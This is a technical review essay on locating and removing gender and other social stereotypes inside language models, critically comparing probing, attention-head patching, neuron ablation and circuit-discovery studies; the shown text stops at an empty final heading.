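In 2016, before the transformer, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied stereotypes in static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and have no further layers. They looked for a direction g, of length 1, that separates pairs such as "she" and "he". The dot product w · g measures how far another word's vector w leans towards one gender, and subtracting (w · g) g from w removes that lean. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) reports that Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such repairs were superficial, because biased information remained in the embeddings. So a stereotype can lie along more than one direction even when each word has only a single vector.

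A transformer also starts from a fixed vector for each token, but its later layers can strengthen, ignore or reverse what that vector contains. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured gender information layer by layer in encoders, which are models such as BERT that read a whole text instead of predicting the next word. They used a dataset of almost 400,000 short biographies and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the gender of each person to someone who already had the model's vectors. With two possible labels and no other information, each label costs one bit. A probe trained on the labels sent so far can make the remaining ones cheaper:

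cost = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | vector i).

Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, the sum runs over all later labels yᵢ, and p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

BERT-large carried a strong gender signal from its first layer, while the smaller BERT-base did not. In all the models, any early signal then weakened until the vectors were less useful than those from a network with random weights. The signal recovered in the last layers and was strongest at the final one. But biographies usually contain names and pronouns, so much of this signal, including in the first layer, may come from recognizing words like "she" rather than from stereotypes such as associating nurses with women.

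Cai and colleagues' tracing experiment is better evidence about jobs, and it suggests that the embedding of "nurse" needs the low MLP layers to produce the bias. Names may be different, since Hernandez and colleagues' map from names to gender worked directly on the embedding. Embeddings could therefore be a major source of the gender associated with "Mary" but contribute only a little to the gender associated with "nurse".

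### Attention heads that carry gender forward

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* introduced a way to look for the heads that carry gender information from "nurse" to the end of the prompt. The experimenter runs the model on "The man said that", saves the output of one head, and inserts it while the model processes "The nurse said that". If y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", then

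indirect effect of a head = y_swapped / y_original − 1.

Replacing the word "nurse" itself, rather than the output of one head, gives the total effect. In this example, the replacement raises y from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 92.6. The paper reports that gender bias is sparse, meaning relatively few components account for much of the effect, and that some of these components amplify one another.

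Dividing by the original ratio gives strongly stereotyped jobs a lot of weight. If the ratio y for another job started at 0.8 and rose to the same 13.1, the total effect would be only about 15. A head that matters for only a few strongly stereotyped jobs can therefore look important for gender bias in general.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods of finding these heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, using 5,083 sentences about 299 professions. The first method swapped the output of a single head at a time, as above. The second, automated circuit discovery, removed connections between components as long as the model's preference between the pronouns remained. The third learned which set of heads to swap together to change the pronoun as much as possible while changing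 the model's other predictions as little as possible.

Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Three random selections of ten heads out of 144 would share only about 0.05 heads on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence. However, the methods are not independent, because they all used the same sentences and replacement words.

Most of the heads were in the last layers, whereas in the 2020 paper they were in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the datasets explain the difference, because the earlier experiments on heads mainly used sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The choice of position may also matter, because Chintam and colleagues changed activations only at the last token and so could not detect heads that process gender at earlier words.

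Both studies also replaced a word such as "nurse" with "man", which is male by definition, so a head that carries factual gender will score as highly as one that carries only a stereotype. These heads probably form a general route for gender information, and facts need a similar route. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found heads in late layers that move a fact from the subject to the end of the prompt, so finding heads that carry gender in late layers does not distinguish stereotypes from facts.

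### Repairing a head without removing it

If a few heads carry most of the bias, changing them should remove it. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) tried this on four small models with a method called ROBIN. ROBIN uses pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered pronouns and ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in their attention weights.

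ROBIN then calculates how the output of each selected head differs between the two sentences of a pair. It does this for up to 400 pairs and keeps the four directions that account for most of the differences. If the rows of V are these four directions, it replaces the head's output x with

x′ = x − VᵀV x.

This removes the part of x along the four directions. Jahan compared this with setting the selected heads to zero. In the table, the gap is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the original and swapped pronouns, in percentage points. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

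| Model, with 20 heads changed | Gap: original | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: four directions removed | Loss: original | Loss: heads zeroed | Loss: four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (144 heads) | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 (144 heads) | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 (72 heads) | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |

Zeroing did much more damage to language modelling in the two GPT models, so these heads evidently have other functions too. The gender signal is hard to separate from those functions by whole heads, but much easier to separate by directions within a head.

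Removing the 20 heads ranked most sensitive, 14% of GPT-2's heads, left about two-thirds of the model's gap. Either other components carry much of the gap or the ranking missed important heads. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the three rankings Jahan compared shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads. Comparing quite different sets of heads would have been more informative.

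It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects a stereotype. Swapping "he" for "she" can change a sentence's probability even if the model doesn't associate the job with either gender, because one pronoun may be more common. On the StereoSet benchmark, the repaired GPT-2 gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 61.7% of pairs, slightly more than the original's 60.2%. BERT and DistilGPT-2 also scored slightly worse after the repair. ROBIN made the models less sensitive to which pronoun appeared, but there is little sign that it weakened their stereotypes more broadly. Jahan bases no main claim on StereoSet and doesn't present the selected heads as a causal explanation.

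### Bias neurons in the top two layers

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that late layers carry stereotypes. It studies MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B, using English, Chinese, German and Filipino prompts. A typical prompt asks the model to fill the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the bias is the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to "Women" and "Men".

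Gamboa and colleagues scored neurons much as Niu and colleagues had done for grammar, but used the slope of this gap. For a neuron with normal activation w and m small steps,

score = (w/m) Σₖ ∂gap/∂w, evaluated at activation (k/m)w, for k = 1 to m.

Most of the highest-scoring neurons in Llama were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. Many of the same patterns appeared in the other models. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced bias on a separate set of questions by 22% to 85%, depending on the model.

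The scoring method favours late neurons, though. With enough steps, the sum approximates

gap(w) − gap(0),

which is the change one would see after switching off that neuron alone. If a thousand neurons in a middle layer each add a little to the bias, none of them will score highly. Later layers may also compensate for the loss of one middle neuron, but no layer comes after layer 32 to compensate for a neuron there. A high concentration of top-scoring neurons near the output is therefore compatible with a bias that arises much earlier and is spread over many neurons.

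The prompts may shift the result in the same direction, since the answer to each prompt is the name of a group. A late neuron that makes the word "Women" more likely directly affects the measured gap, whether or not it has anything to do with sensitivity. This would also explain why any two languages shared only 6.6% to 30.6% of their 500 selected neurons, since they use different words for women. But different kinds of bias shared up to 80.8% of their neurons, even though they involve different groups and hence different words, so some of the neurons must do something more general.

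Disability was an exception to the concentration in late layers. In Llama, the neurons linked to disability bias were noticeably more common in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that the model may learn and process this bias differently.

### A probe peak in the middle and an influence peak at the end

Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes did best in the middle layers, while estimated influence on the output peaked at the last layer. The two peaks were 53% of the network's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

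The probes classified answers as correct or stereotyped, using each layer's vectors averaged over the whole sequence. At the best layer, their average F1 score was 0.845 in Llama, 0.894 in Qwen and 0.899 in Gemma. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 0.5, which is chance level, so the real probes had detected a difference between the two kinds of answer.

That difference need not be a stereotype. The text in each question contradicts the stereotyped answer, so the probes may be detecting the contradiction instead. The probes did worse in OLMo-7B, a mainly English model, where the best score was 0.757 in English but averaged 0.556 in Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. A model that processes Turkish poorly may not represent the contradiction between an answer and a Turkish text. It may also have learned fewer stereotypes from Turkish, so the lower scores do not show whether the probes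 detect stereotypes or contradictions.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured influence in two ways. They first compared texts with and without the decisive evidence, which shows where the evidence begins to change the answer. They then compared answers for and against the stereotype when the evidence was present. In this second comparison, the late layers had negative scores, which they interpret as a shift away from the stereotyped answer. Neither comparison separates the stereotype from the model's use of the evidence. The probes also used sequences that already contained an answer, whereas the influence scores concern an answer the model has yet to give.

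The late peak has a more general explanation. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference between a clean and a corrupted run at layer l includes what every earlier component contributed to it:

a_clean(l) − a_corrupted(l) = Σ Δc(k), for all k up to l.

Here, Δc(k) is the difference between the two runs in what layer k adds, with the embedding as layer 0. Suppose later layers pass these differences on unchanged, and consider one token position in a four-layer network. The numbers are invented.

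| Layer | New contribution to the correct answer's lead | Influence measured on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

In a simplified network where influence accumulates across layers, it could peak at layer 4 even though layer 2 contributed 20 times as much as layer 4. The increase from each layer to the next would show where the signal arises. Real networks are more complicated because later layers also transform or cancel what they receive, and attention keeps bringing information to the last token from other positions. Residual-stream vectors also tend to grow longer with depth, which can enlarge the differences between runs. The linear estimate used in attribution patching is usually more accurate when few layers remain.

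In Llama, the average absolute influence over all layers was 0.237, or 60% of the 0.394 at the last layer. Much of the effect therefore seems to have been present well before the last layer, although taking absolute values also counts noise as influence. Because influence peaked at the last layer in all three models, the 36–53% gap mostly reflects how far before that layer the probes did best. Entity facts could easily show a similar gap.

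Tumurchuluun and colleagues also removed individual features that sparse autoencoders had found in the residual stream. In Llama, they tested 535 features from one set of autoencoders. Removing a feature lowered the measured bias in 62.5% of cases and often raised it in the others. A feature's depth did not predict whether removing it raised or lowered the bias, and features in later layers had, if anything, slightly smaller effects. We would not expect this if most of the bias arose in the last layers.

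This evidence is weak, because the average effect was close to zero with another set of autoencoders for the same model. The presence of relevant features at many depths also does not show that the stereotype is spread out, because the researchers selected the top three features for every kind of bias and every layer, so they were bound to find them throughout the network.

### Probes with a different target

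In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used probes but found the best layers higher up. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat 7B sentence openings such as "The violence was carried out by a" and recorded the MLP outputs at the last token. Then they trained a small network for each of the 32 layers to predict which groups the model was likely to name next.

The scores generally rose with depth, then typically fell in the last two layers. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the nine best layers were between 19 and 30 and had an average F1 of 0.92. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models mainly encode stereotypes in the middle and deeper MLP layers, as they had expected from research on facts.

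But a probe that predicts the model's next word should improve at later layers, because they are closer to the output. For physical appearance, the average over all 32 layers was 0.85, so the early layers did not score much lower. The probes may also have had an easy task. The dataset contained ten sentences for each concept, such as "violence", and a random split would put sentences about the same concept in both the training and the test data. A probe could then score well by identifying the concept and matching it to the group it was paired with in training, even at a layer where the model had not yet associated the two.

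Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probes for the gender of a person in a biography worked best at the final layer. Xiao and colleagues' probes for the group a model is about to name worked best in the upper part of the network, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues' probes for whether an answer is correct or stereotyped worked best nearer the middle. There is no reason why these three things should be easiest to detect at the same depth, even in one model.

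### Why different methods find different components

Methods can give different results even for the same model and sentence. For example, a hypothetical network might have three components that could affect the choice between "she" and "he". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Component | Output after "nurse" | Output after "man" | Effect of each unit on the lead of "she" | Can a probe tell the words apart? | Fall in the lead if set to zero | Fall in the lead if swapped with "man" |
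|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | No | 5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 2 |

Setting components to zero makes A look most important, because A increases the model's preference for "she" after any word, not just "nurse". A probe finds gender information in B, but the model doesn't use that information. Only the swap singles out C, whose output differs between the words and affects the answer. A gradient would rate A and C equally, because it measures how the answer responds to a small change in a component's output, not how much that output differs between the words.

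The choice of reference input therefore affects what the scores measure. Gamboa and colleagues compared each neuron with zero, so their scores can include a general preference like A's. Chintam and colleagues compared "nurse" with "man", which excludes such a preference but includes factual gender. Comparing "nurse" with a job the model treats as gender-neutral would come closer to isolating the stereotype.

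The choice of benchmark can matter just as much. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method called DiffHeads, which looks for biased attention heads in a model's free-form responses. It asks questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either demanding a direct answer or asking the model to reason step by step. A response counts as unfair if it chooses a group and as fair if it declines. Each head then receives a score for each kind of response:

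S = (1/|R|) Σᵣ ([cᵣ · v]₊)².

R is the set of response tokens, cᵣ is what the head adds to the residual stream at token r, and v is a reference direction derived from the response. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. The supposed bias heads are those that rank among the highest for unfair responses but not for fair ones.

Alam used the same scores to make another map, comparing long responses with short ones regardless of fairness. Its correlation with the fairness map was −0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The heads seemed to track length rather than fairness, since choosing a group takes fewer words than explaining why one won't. Several further correlational checks also suggested this.

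Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with instructions to answer either very briefly or in detail, which produced short fair responses and long unfair ones. Among the brief responses, length explained only 1% of the variation in the attention heads' scores, but the scores' correlation with the fairness label was still about 0.7.

The scores don't necessarily measure unfairness either. In 59 of the 60 brief responses, the fairness label matched whether the response named a group, mostly because a response had to name a group to count as unfair. A head that responds to the word "women" would get the same score as one that contributes to a prejudice about women. Across all four kinds of prompt, the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in scores, more than length or the fairness label did.

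Alam repeated the analysis in eight variants, and none reproduced the original finding that the heads were concentrated in late layers. In seven, the heads were in earlier layers than chance would predict. The choice of v also strongly affected which heads were selected. Two versions that both fitted the original description each selected ten heads, only two of which were the same.

Alam then zeroed the selected heads and compared the result with zeroing each of ten random sets, which had as many heads in each layer as the selected set. Without this matching, a difference might only show that heads at one depth matter more than heads at another. The ranges exclude random sets that produced too many unusable responses.

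| Model | Unfair responses: original model | Selected heads zeroed | Random sets zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 76% | 78% | 64–100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 71% | 80% | 60–89% |

A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads reduce bias, increase it or make no difference. The test could detect a real effect, because zeroing the opposite set (heads with high scores for fair responses but not for unfair ones) changed 21 responses across the two models from declining to choosing a group, and none in the other direction.

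One selected set seemed to reduce unfairness in Llama by 12.7 percentage points, but Alam excluded the result as damage to the model because 31% of the responses were then impossible to classify.

Alam's study used only 60 questions to identify heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and it used compressed versions of the models. Attention heads may still carry bias, but the study shows that this method could not separate bias from the wording of the prompt or the words in the response. The method's map is therefore poor evidence for either hypothesis.

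### Which disagreements are evidence of spread?

When two maps of where a stereotype is located come from different methods, benchmarks and models, the difference between them is weak evidence about how the stereotype is stored. This applies to the distance between Tumurchuluun and colleagues' two peaks and to the different depths at which probes work best. It also applies to the disagreement over middle and late heads in GPT-2, at least until someone repeats one of the experiments with the other's sentences and token positions.

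Differences found with the same method and model are more informative. In Llama, the same scoring method found disability neurons in earlier layers than most other bias neurons. This suggests that a model does not store all its stereotypes in one place, although the wording of the prompts could also explain the difference. Each stereotype might still be fairly localized rather than spread over many sites.

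Limisiewicz and colleagues used one method to study a single kind of bias in LLaMA and found two regions, an early one at the profession and a later one at the end of the prompt. These could be successive stages of one process, like the stages of factual recall. GPT-2 kept two-thirds of the gap without its 20 top-ranked heads, which is more direct evidence that a bias depends on many components, subject to the doubts about Jahan's ranking and measure. But none of these studies applied the same test to entity facts. GPT-2 might recall the location of the Space Needle just as well without its 20 top-ranked heads for that fact.

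## What else is lost when the components behind a stereotype are ablated?

When Jahan set 20 of GPT-2's attention heads to zero, about two-thirds of the pronoun gap remained, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. An ablation therefore measures both how much of the stereotype is lost and how much else is lost with it. Widespread damage to the model's other abilities doesn't show that the stereotype is spread through the network.

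### What an ablation can show

If switching off a component removes a behaviour, and switching off similar components doesn't, the behaviour depends on that component. If switching it off changes nothing, the component may not contribute to the behaviour, or the model may have other ways to produce the same output.

Ablating components one at a time can hide their contributions if only probabilities are measured, even when those contributions simply add. Suppose that only "she" and "he" are possible, and that two components each add 3 to the lead in score that "she" has over "he". With a lead of 6, "she" has a probability of 99.8%. Removing either component leaves a lead of 3 and a probability of 95.3%, so each seems to contribute less than five percentage points, although it supplied half of the lead. Removing both lowers the probability to 50%. With redundancy, even the lead hardly changes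 when one component is removed, because a backup component then contributes more.

An experimenter can also keep a small circuit and ablate everything else. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it but may not be necessary. For example, if a network had two complete copies of an association, the behaviour would survive the ablation of either one.

Large effects can mislead too. Setting a neuron to zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training, and a behaviour can then disappear because the model no longer works properly. Mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, usually disrupts the model less. Ablating the same number of random components helps to show whether the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

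### One circuit for "nurse" and "sister"

Each prompt in GKnow, the benchmark by Veloso and Schütze, contains one kind of gender clue, and the model must answer with another kind. The five kinds are pronouns, explicit words such as "female", names, factually gendered nouns and stereotyped terms, which makes 20 combinations of clue and answer. A prompt counts as stereotypical if a stereotyped term is either the clue or the answer.

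Most of the analysis covers prompts whose answer is a pronoun or an explicit gender word, because the models assigned the other expected answers probabilities well below 1%. The results therefore concern predicting "she" from "nurse", not the reverse.

To find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, Veloso and Schütze scored edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input. They used a refinement of attribution patching:

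score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂z_v, for k = 1 to m.

Here z_u is the output of component u on the original prompt, and z′_u is its output on a version with a subject of the opposite gender. The gradient shows how the task measure L changes with the input of v. They averaged it over five blends of the two prompts (m = 5), because a single gradient can poorly predict the effect of a large change. They then kept the 10,000 highest-scoring edges, then the 20,000 highest, and so on, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance with all other edges ablated. 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total, and 100,000 are less than 7%.

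A circuit found for one task can be tested on another, and the share of the model's performance it recovers is called its cross-task faithfulness. In Llama, circuits for predicting explicit gender words scored 77.2% on average on tasks of that type and 72.9% on pronoun tasks. The circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype scored 100% on predicting gender from a pronoun, higher than the circuit found for that task.

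The complete recovery is not very surprising. In "She identifies as", the first word gives the gender, and the model only has to carry it forward and produce "female". In "The nurse identifies as", the model must also infer a gender for "nurse", so a circuit for this harder task should also work for the easier one. Transfer in the other direction is more informative. Circuits for words such as "sister" also did well on stereotypical prompts, so there is probably no large set of connections that only stereotypes need.

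However, the scoring method makes this result more likely. Veloso and Schütze, like Chintam and colleagues, replaced stereotyped subjects with words such as "woman", so edges that carry only factual gender information also score highly.

The circuit shared by all the gender tasks also differed between the two models. In the middle layers, its connections mostly involved attention in Llama but mostly ran between MLP layers in Olmo. Researchers have reported a similar difference between model families for facts.

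### Removing fifty neurons

Veloso and Schütze then looked for individual MLP neurons that predict gender from a stereotype, using the gradient method that Niu and colleagues had applied to grammar. They ablated the 50 highest-scoring neurons, about one in 9,000 of those in Llama's MLP layers.

The table gives the average probabilities of three answers. For a nurse prompt, the expected answer is "she", the opposite is "he" and the neutral one is "they". The probabilities add up to 100%, so they are shares among these three words. The last column, calculated from the averages, is a rough measure of how strongly the model prefers one gender to the other.

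| Model and treatment of 50 neurons | Prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral | Expected ÷ opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none ablated | Stereotypical | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 2.3 |
| Llama, set to zero | Stereotypical | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 2.0 |
| Llama, set to mean | Stereotypical | 61.5% | 31.2% | 7.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama, none ablated | Factual | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 12.8 |
| Llama, set to zero | Factual | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 6.5 |
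| Llama, set to mean | Factual | 88.2% | 9.7% | 2.1% | 9.1 |
| Olmo, none ablated | Stereotypical | 63.7% | 26.6% | 9.7% | 2.4 |
| Olmo, set to mean | Stereotypical | 49.8% | 32.8% | 17.5% | 1.5 |
| Olmo, none ablated | Factual | 90.1% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 11.3 |
| Olmo, set to mean | Factual | 57.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 2.3 |

Setting the neurons to zero in Llama lowered the expected answer's score by 20.6 points on stereotypical prompts and 11.6 on factual ones. The difference suggests that stereotypes are partly separable from factual gender, but we would expect a smaller fall on factual prompts even if the neurons mattered equally for both, because the model starts out much more confident in those answers.

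On stereotypical prompts, all the probability that the expected answer lost went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender became less likely too. The ratio of expected to opposite answers hardly changed on these prompts but halved on factual ones, so by that measure the ablation weakened the gender association of "sister" more than that of "nurse". A shift from "she" to "they" after "nurse" may be what someone wants, but it isn't evidence that the model stores the stereotype separately.

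Another experiment suggests that some of these neurons make the model more likely to predict pronouns in general. Veloso and Schütze collected Olmo's ten most likely next words for prompts about stereotyped subjects. When they set five neurons to zero, the number of personal pronouns in these lists fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

Whether stereotypes seem separable from facts also depends on the kind of ablation. With mean ablation in Olmo, the expected answer lost 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and 32.5 on factual ones. After ablation, the model's preference for the correct gender on factual prompts was about as weak as its original preference for the stereotyped gender on stereotypical prompts.

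Two controls show that the chosen neurons matter more than random ones and that the important neurons are not specific to stereotypes. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed no probability by more than 0.02 points. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypical prompts. If stereotypes had strong neurons of their own, this should have made the stereotyped answer less likely, but its probability rose by 0.3 points and no prediction changed. Many weak stereotype-specific neurons could still exist, because removing 50 of them might have too small an effect to notice.

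Most of this does not show up on StereoSet. On its 104 suitable gender sentences, zeroing 50 neurons in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotyped completion from 65.3% to 62.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. On DiFair, a benchmark of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, zeroing only ten neurons reduced the gap between male and female words from 45.6 to 40.3 points in sentences that contain a gender cue. In sentences without a cue, where a gap would indicate bias, the change was small and not significant.

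### Names may be a separate case

GKnow counts names as factual gender, so its factual prompts include names such as Mary. A model learns that people named Mary tend to be women much as it learns that nurses do, although the association is far stronger for Mary. Veloso and Schütze don't report the ablation results for names separately, so some of the damage to factual gender may be damage to guesses based on such associations. Circuits for names also transferred worst to other tasks, which suggests that the model handles names somewhat differently.

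That could help explain why Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found stereotypes easier to separate. They had Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, label lists of names and professions by race or gender. They aimed to remove the stereotyped labelling of professions while keeping the model's ability to label names. To do this, they ablated features found by sparse autoencoders, choosing up to 100 per layer by either their estimated effect on the answer or their correlation with a demographic group.

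Ablating the features with the greatest estimated effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the recognition of names. The improvement could be modest, as when removing the features that mattered most for the gender of names reduced profession bias by 6%, while accuracy on names rose by 0.75%.

How much this says about stereotypes depends on the measure. Shan and Mueller compared the distribution of labels with an even split, using

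KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)],

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is the share in the reference distribution. If P(c) pools all 41 professions, as the definition suggests, a model could call half the jobs female and half male, follow the stereotype every time, and still score a perfect zero. The ablation may then have corrected an overall lean towards one gender and left "nurse" and "engineer" as they were.

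The same approach failed on a third task, predicting the education a job requires. Removing the features with the greatest estimated effect made the answers more skewed overall, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". Removing features chosen by correlation worked better. So even within one model, the best features to remove depend on the association being targeted.

### Few layers, but changing connections

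In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) describe bias as "highly localized", but they also report that removing it damages other abilities. They studied GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, from 2019, and Llama-2, from 2023. They used prompts about nationality, such as "Afghan people are so", and prompts about jobs, such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". For the nationality prompts, they used a sentiment classifier to sort the ten most likely next words into positive and negative.

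They scored edges by replacing the nationality with "Emirati", for which they had observed no bias, and the job with "broadcaster", which produced the most gender-neutral predictions. The scores should therefore reflect less factual gender information than scores from a swap with "man" would.

The important edges were mainly in layers 2–6 of GPT-2 Small, layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and layers 0–11 and 30–31 of Llama-2. The 14 layers listed for Llama-2 would be nearly half of a 32-layer model. Chandna and colleagues say they list only layers with more than 20% of the important edges, but 14 layers can't each have more than 20%, so it is unclear how concentrated the edges are.

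Their ablation results are not strong evidence of localization either. Reducing the bias measure by 90% required removing about 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. It is unclear from the description whether these are percentages of all edges or of those already ranked as important. If they are of all edges, removing so many would probably disrupt almost any behaviour. The measure also sums only the probabilities of positive or male words, so it falls whenever the model becomes less likely to produce such a word, even if negative or female words become less likely by the same proportion.

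The important edges could change with a prompt's wording or with fine-tuning. Adding "As expected" before "Afghan people are so" left little overlap between the old and new sets of important edges, although the meaning barely changed. For jobs, the overlap between two sentence frames was substantial. Nationality and gender bias shared few edges or none. When Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, the bias stayed the same but the important edges changed. The models may have several routes to the same output and shift between them, or the edge scores may be sensitive to small changes that don't matter. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons linked to a fact also changed with the wording of the question.

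To measure side effects, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values carried by the top 400, 1,000 or 3,000 edges, depending on the model, with values from the neutral prompt. They then tested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (the CoLA benchmark) and on finding names of people, places and organizations in text.

The loss in performance on other tasks varied widely. In GPT-2 Small, reducing nationality bias by 30–36% lowered the CoLA score by 18–23% and the name-finding score by 13–20%, whereas reducing gender bias by 20–22% lowered each score by less than 3%. In Llama-2, performance suffered more from reducing gender bias. It dropped by 4–7% when gender bias fell by 25–29%, but by at most 2.1% when nationality bias fell by 9% or 35%, depending on the sentence frame. GPT-2 Large had the worst results for gender, with a 6–10% drop on CoLA when bias fell by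 only 1–3%. These uneven results don't suggest a fixed ratio between bias removed and performance lost, although Chandna and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping performance.

### One to three neurons per stereotype

In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026), Voria, Openja and colleagues make the strongest claim that stereotypes are localized. They treated stereotypes like facts, writing each as a triple such as (young people, lack, work ethic), and looked for them with the original method for finding knowledge neurons. They extracted 1,018 triples from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, and used GPT-4o mini to write ten prompts for each. BERT then had to fill in the blank in prompts such as "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic".

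In four versions of BERT, the method found an average of only 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype, and different stereotypes shared few of them. Voria and colleagues conclude that bias is localized in the same way as facts. But Niu and colleagues, using a similar method, found that grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts. The method also keeps only the highest-scoring neurons that recur across prompts, so the short lists are partly a result of the method itself. It would produce a similarly short list for a stereotype that depended on two strong neurons and a thousand weak ones.

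Voria and colleagues tested the neurons by switching off about 13 to 18 per category of bias and measuring perplexity, which here is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the stereotyped group as the missing word. They used prompts from other categories as controls.

| Model | Perplexity on the targeted stereotypes | Perplexity on other stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | × 1.93 | × 1.30 |
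| BERT-base, uncased | × 2.34 | × 2.03 |
| BERT-large, cased | × 1.71 | × 1.31 |
| BERT-large, uncased | × 1.75 | × 1.42 |

The effect was clearly selective in three of the models, but much less so in BERT-base uncased, where perplexity also doubled on the controls. The controls are stereotypes too, so they don't test whether the neurons also carry facts. A rise in perplexity also doesn't prove that the stereotype became weaker, because the probabilities of "young people" and "old people" in the blank might have fallen by the same amount.

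Voria and colleagues also tested BERT-large on texts from software development. They report only minor losses, but accuracy fell by an average of 23 points on sentiment and 20 on tone. All of that came from the version without fine-tuning, which lost 46 and 40 points, while the fine-tuned versions didn't change on these tasks. I would not read much into the large losses in either direction. They could mean that the neurons also help to represent emotion, but BERT has no trained sentiment classifier before fine-tuning, so the untuned version's scores may depend on an arbitrary output layer.

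### Ablations that change almost nothing

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, a thesis on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, ablation had hardly any effect. The first experiment scored each feature of GPT-2 by how much more strongly it responded to a stereotyped word than to an anti-stereotyped or unrelated one:

score = ½ (a_stereotype / a_anti + a_stereotype / a_unrelated),

where each a is the feature's activation. Zeroing the top 100 features of each type, one at a time, changed the likelihood of the stereotyped sentence by 0.01% to 0.03% on average. The largest reduction in the table of results is 0.71%, although the text gives 2.38%. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

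The thesis attributes this to redundancy, but the cause may be the score, because a ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero. With invented activations of 0.01 for the stereotyped word, 0.0000001 for the anti-stereotyped word and 0.01 for the unrelated one, the score is about 50,000, even though all three activations are tiny. The highest real score was above 700,000. Many of the top features may therefore have contributed little even before ablation, and the earlier counts of such features by layer have the same weakness.

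The second experiment trained probes on the outputs of attention heads to distinguish stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences. The probes were right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Removing the roughly 5% of neurons that contributed most to accuracy from the probes' input reduced accuracy to chance. But zeroing about 400 such neurons in the models themselves barely changed the models' preference for stereotypes. On StereoSet, where 50% means no preference for stereotypes, GPT-2's score went from 55.97% to 55.85% and Llama's from 58.22% to 57.68%.

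Redundancy may explain this too. The thesis proposes that many components support a common bias direction in the residual stream, and that attention can restore the signal from the embeddings. In its worked example, though, ablation halves the signal, which should have visibly affected the StereoSet results. Another possibility is that the models don't use what the probes detected, which is a limitation of any probe. A probe on GPT-2's embeddings alone also reached 73%, so the attention heads may have added nothing beyond the identity of the words, such as "dirty" and "clean".

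Ablating progressively larger sets of components would help distinguish these explanations. If the model has backup copies, the stereotype should weaken sharply once the last copy is removed. If the neurons are irrelevant, removing more of the same kind should still have no effect on the stereotype until the model breaks down.

### Localized and entangled at once

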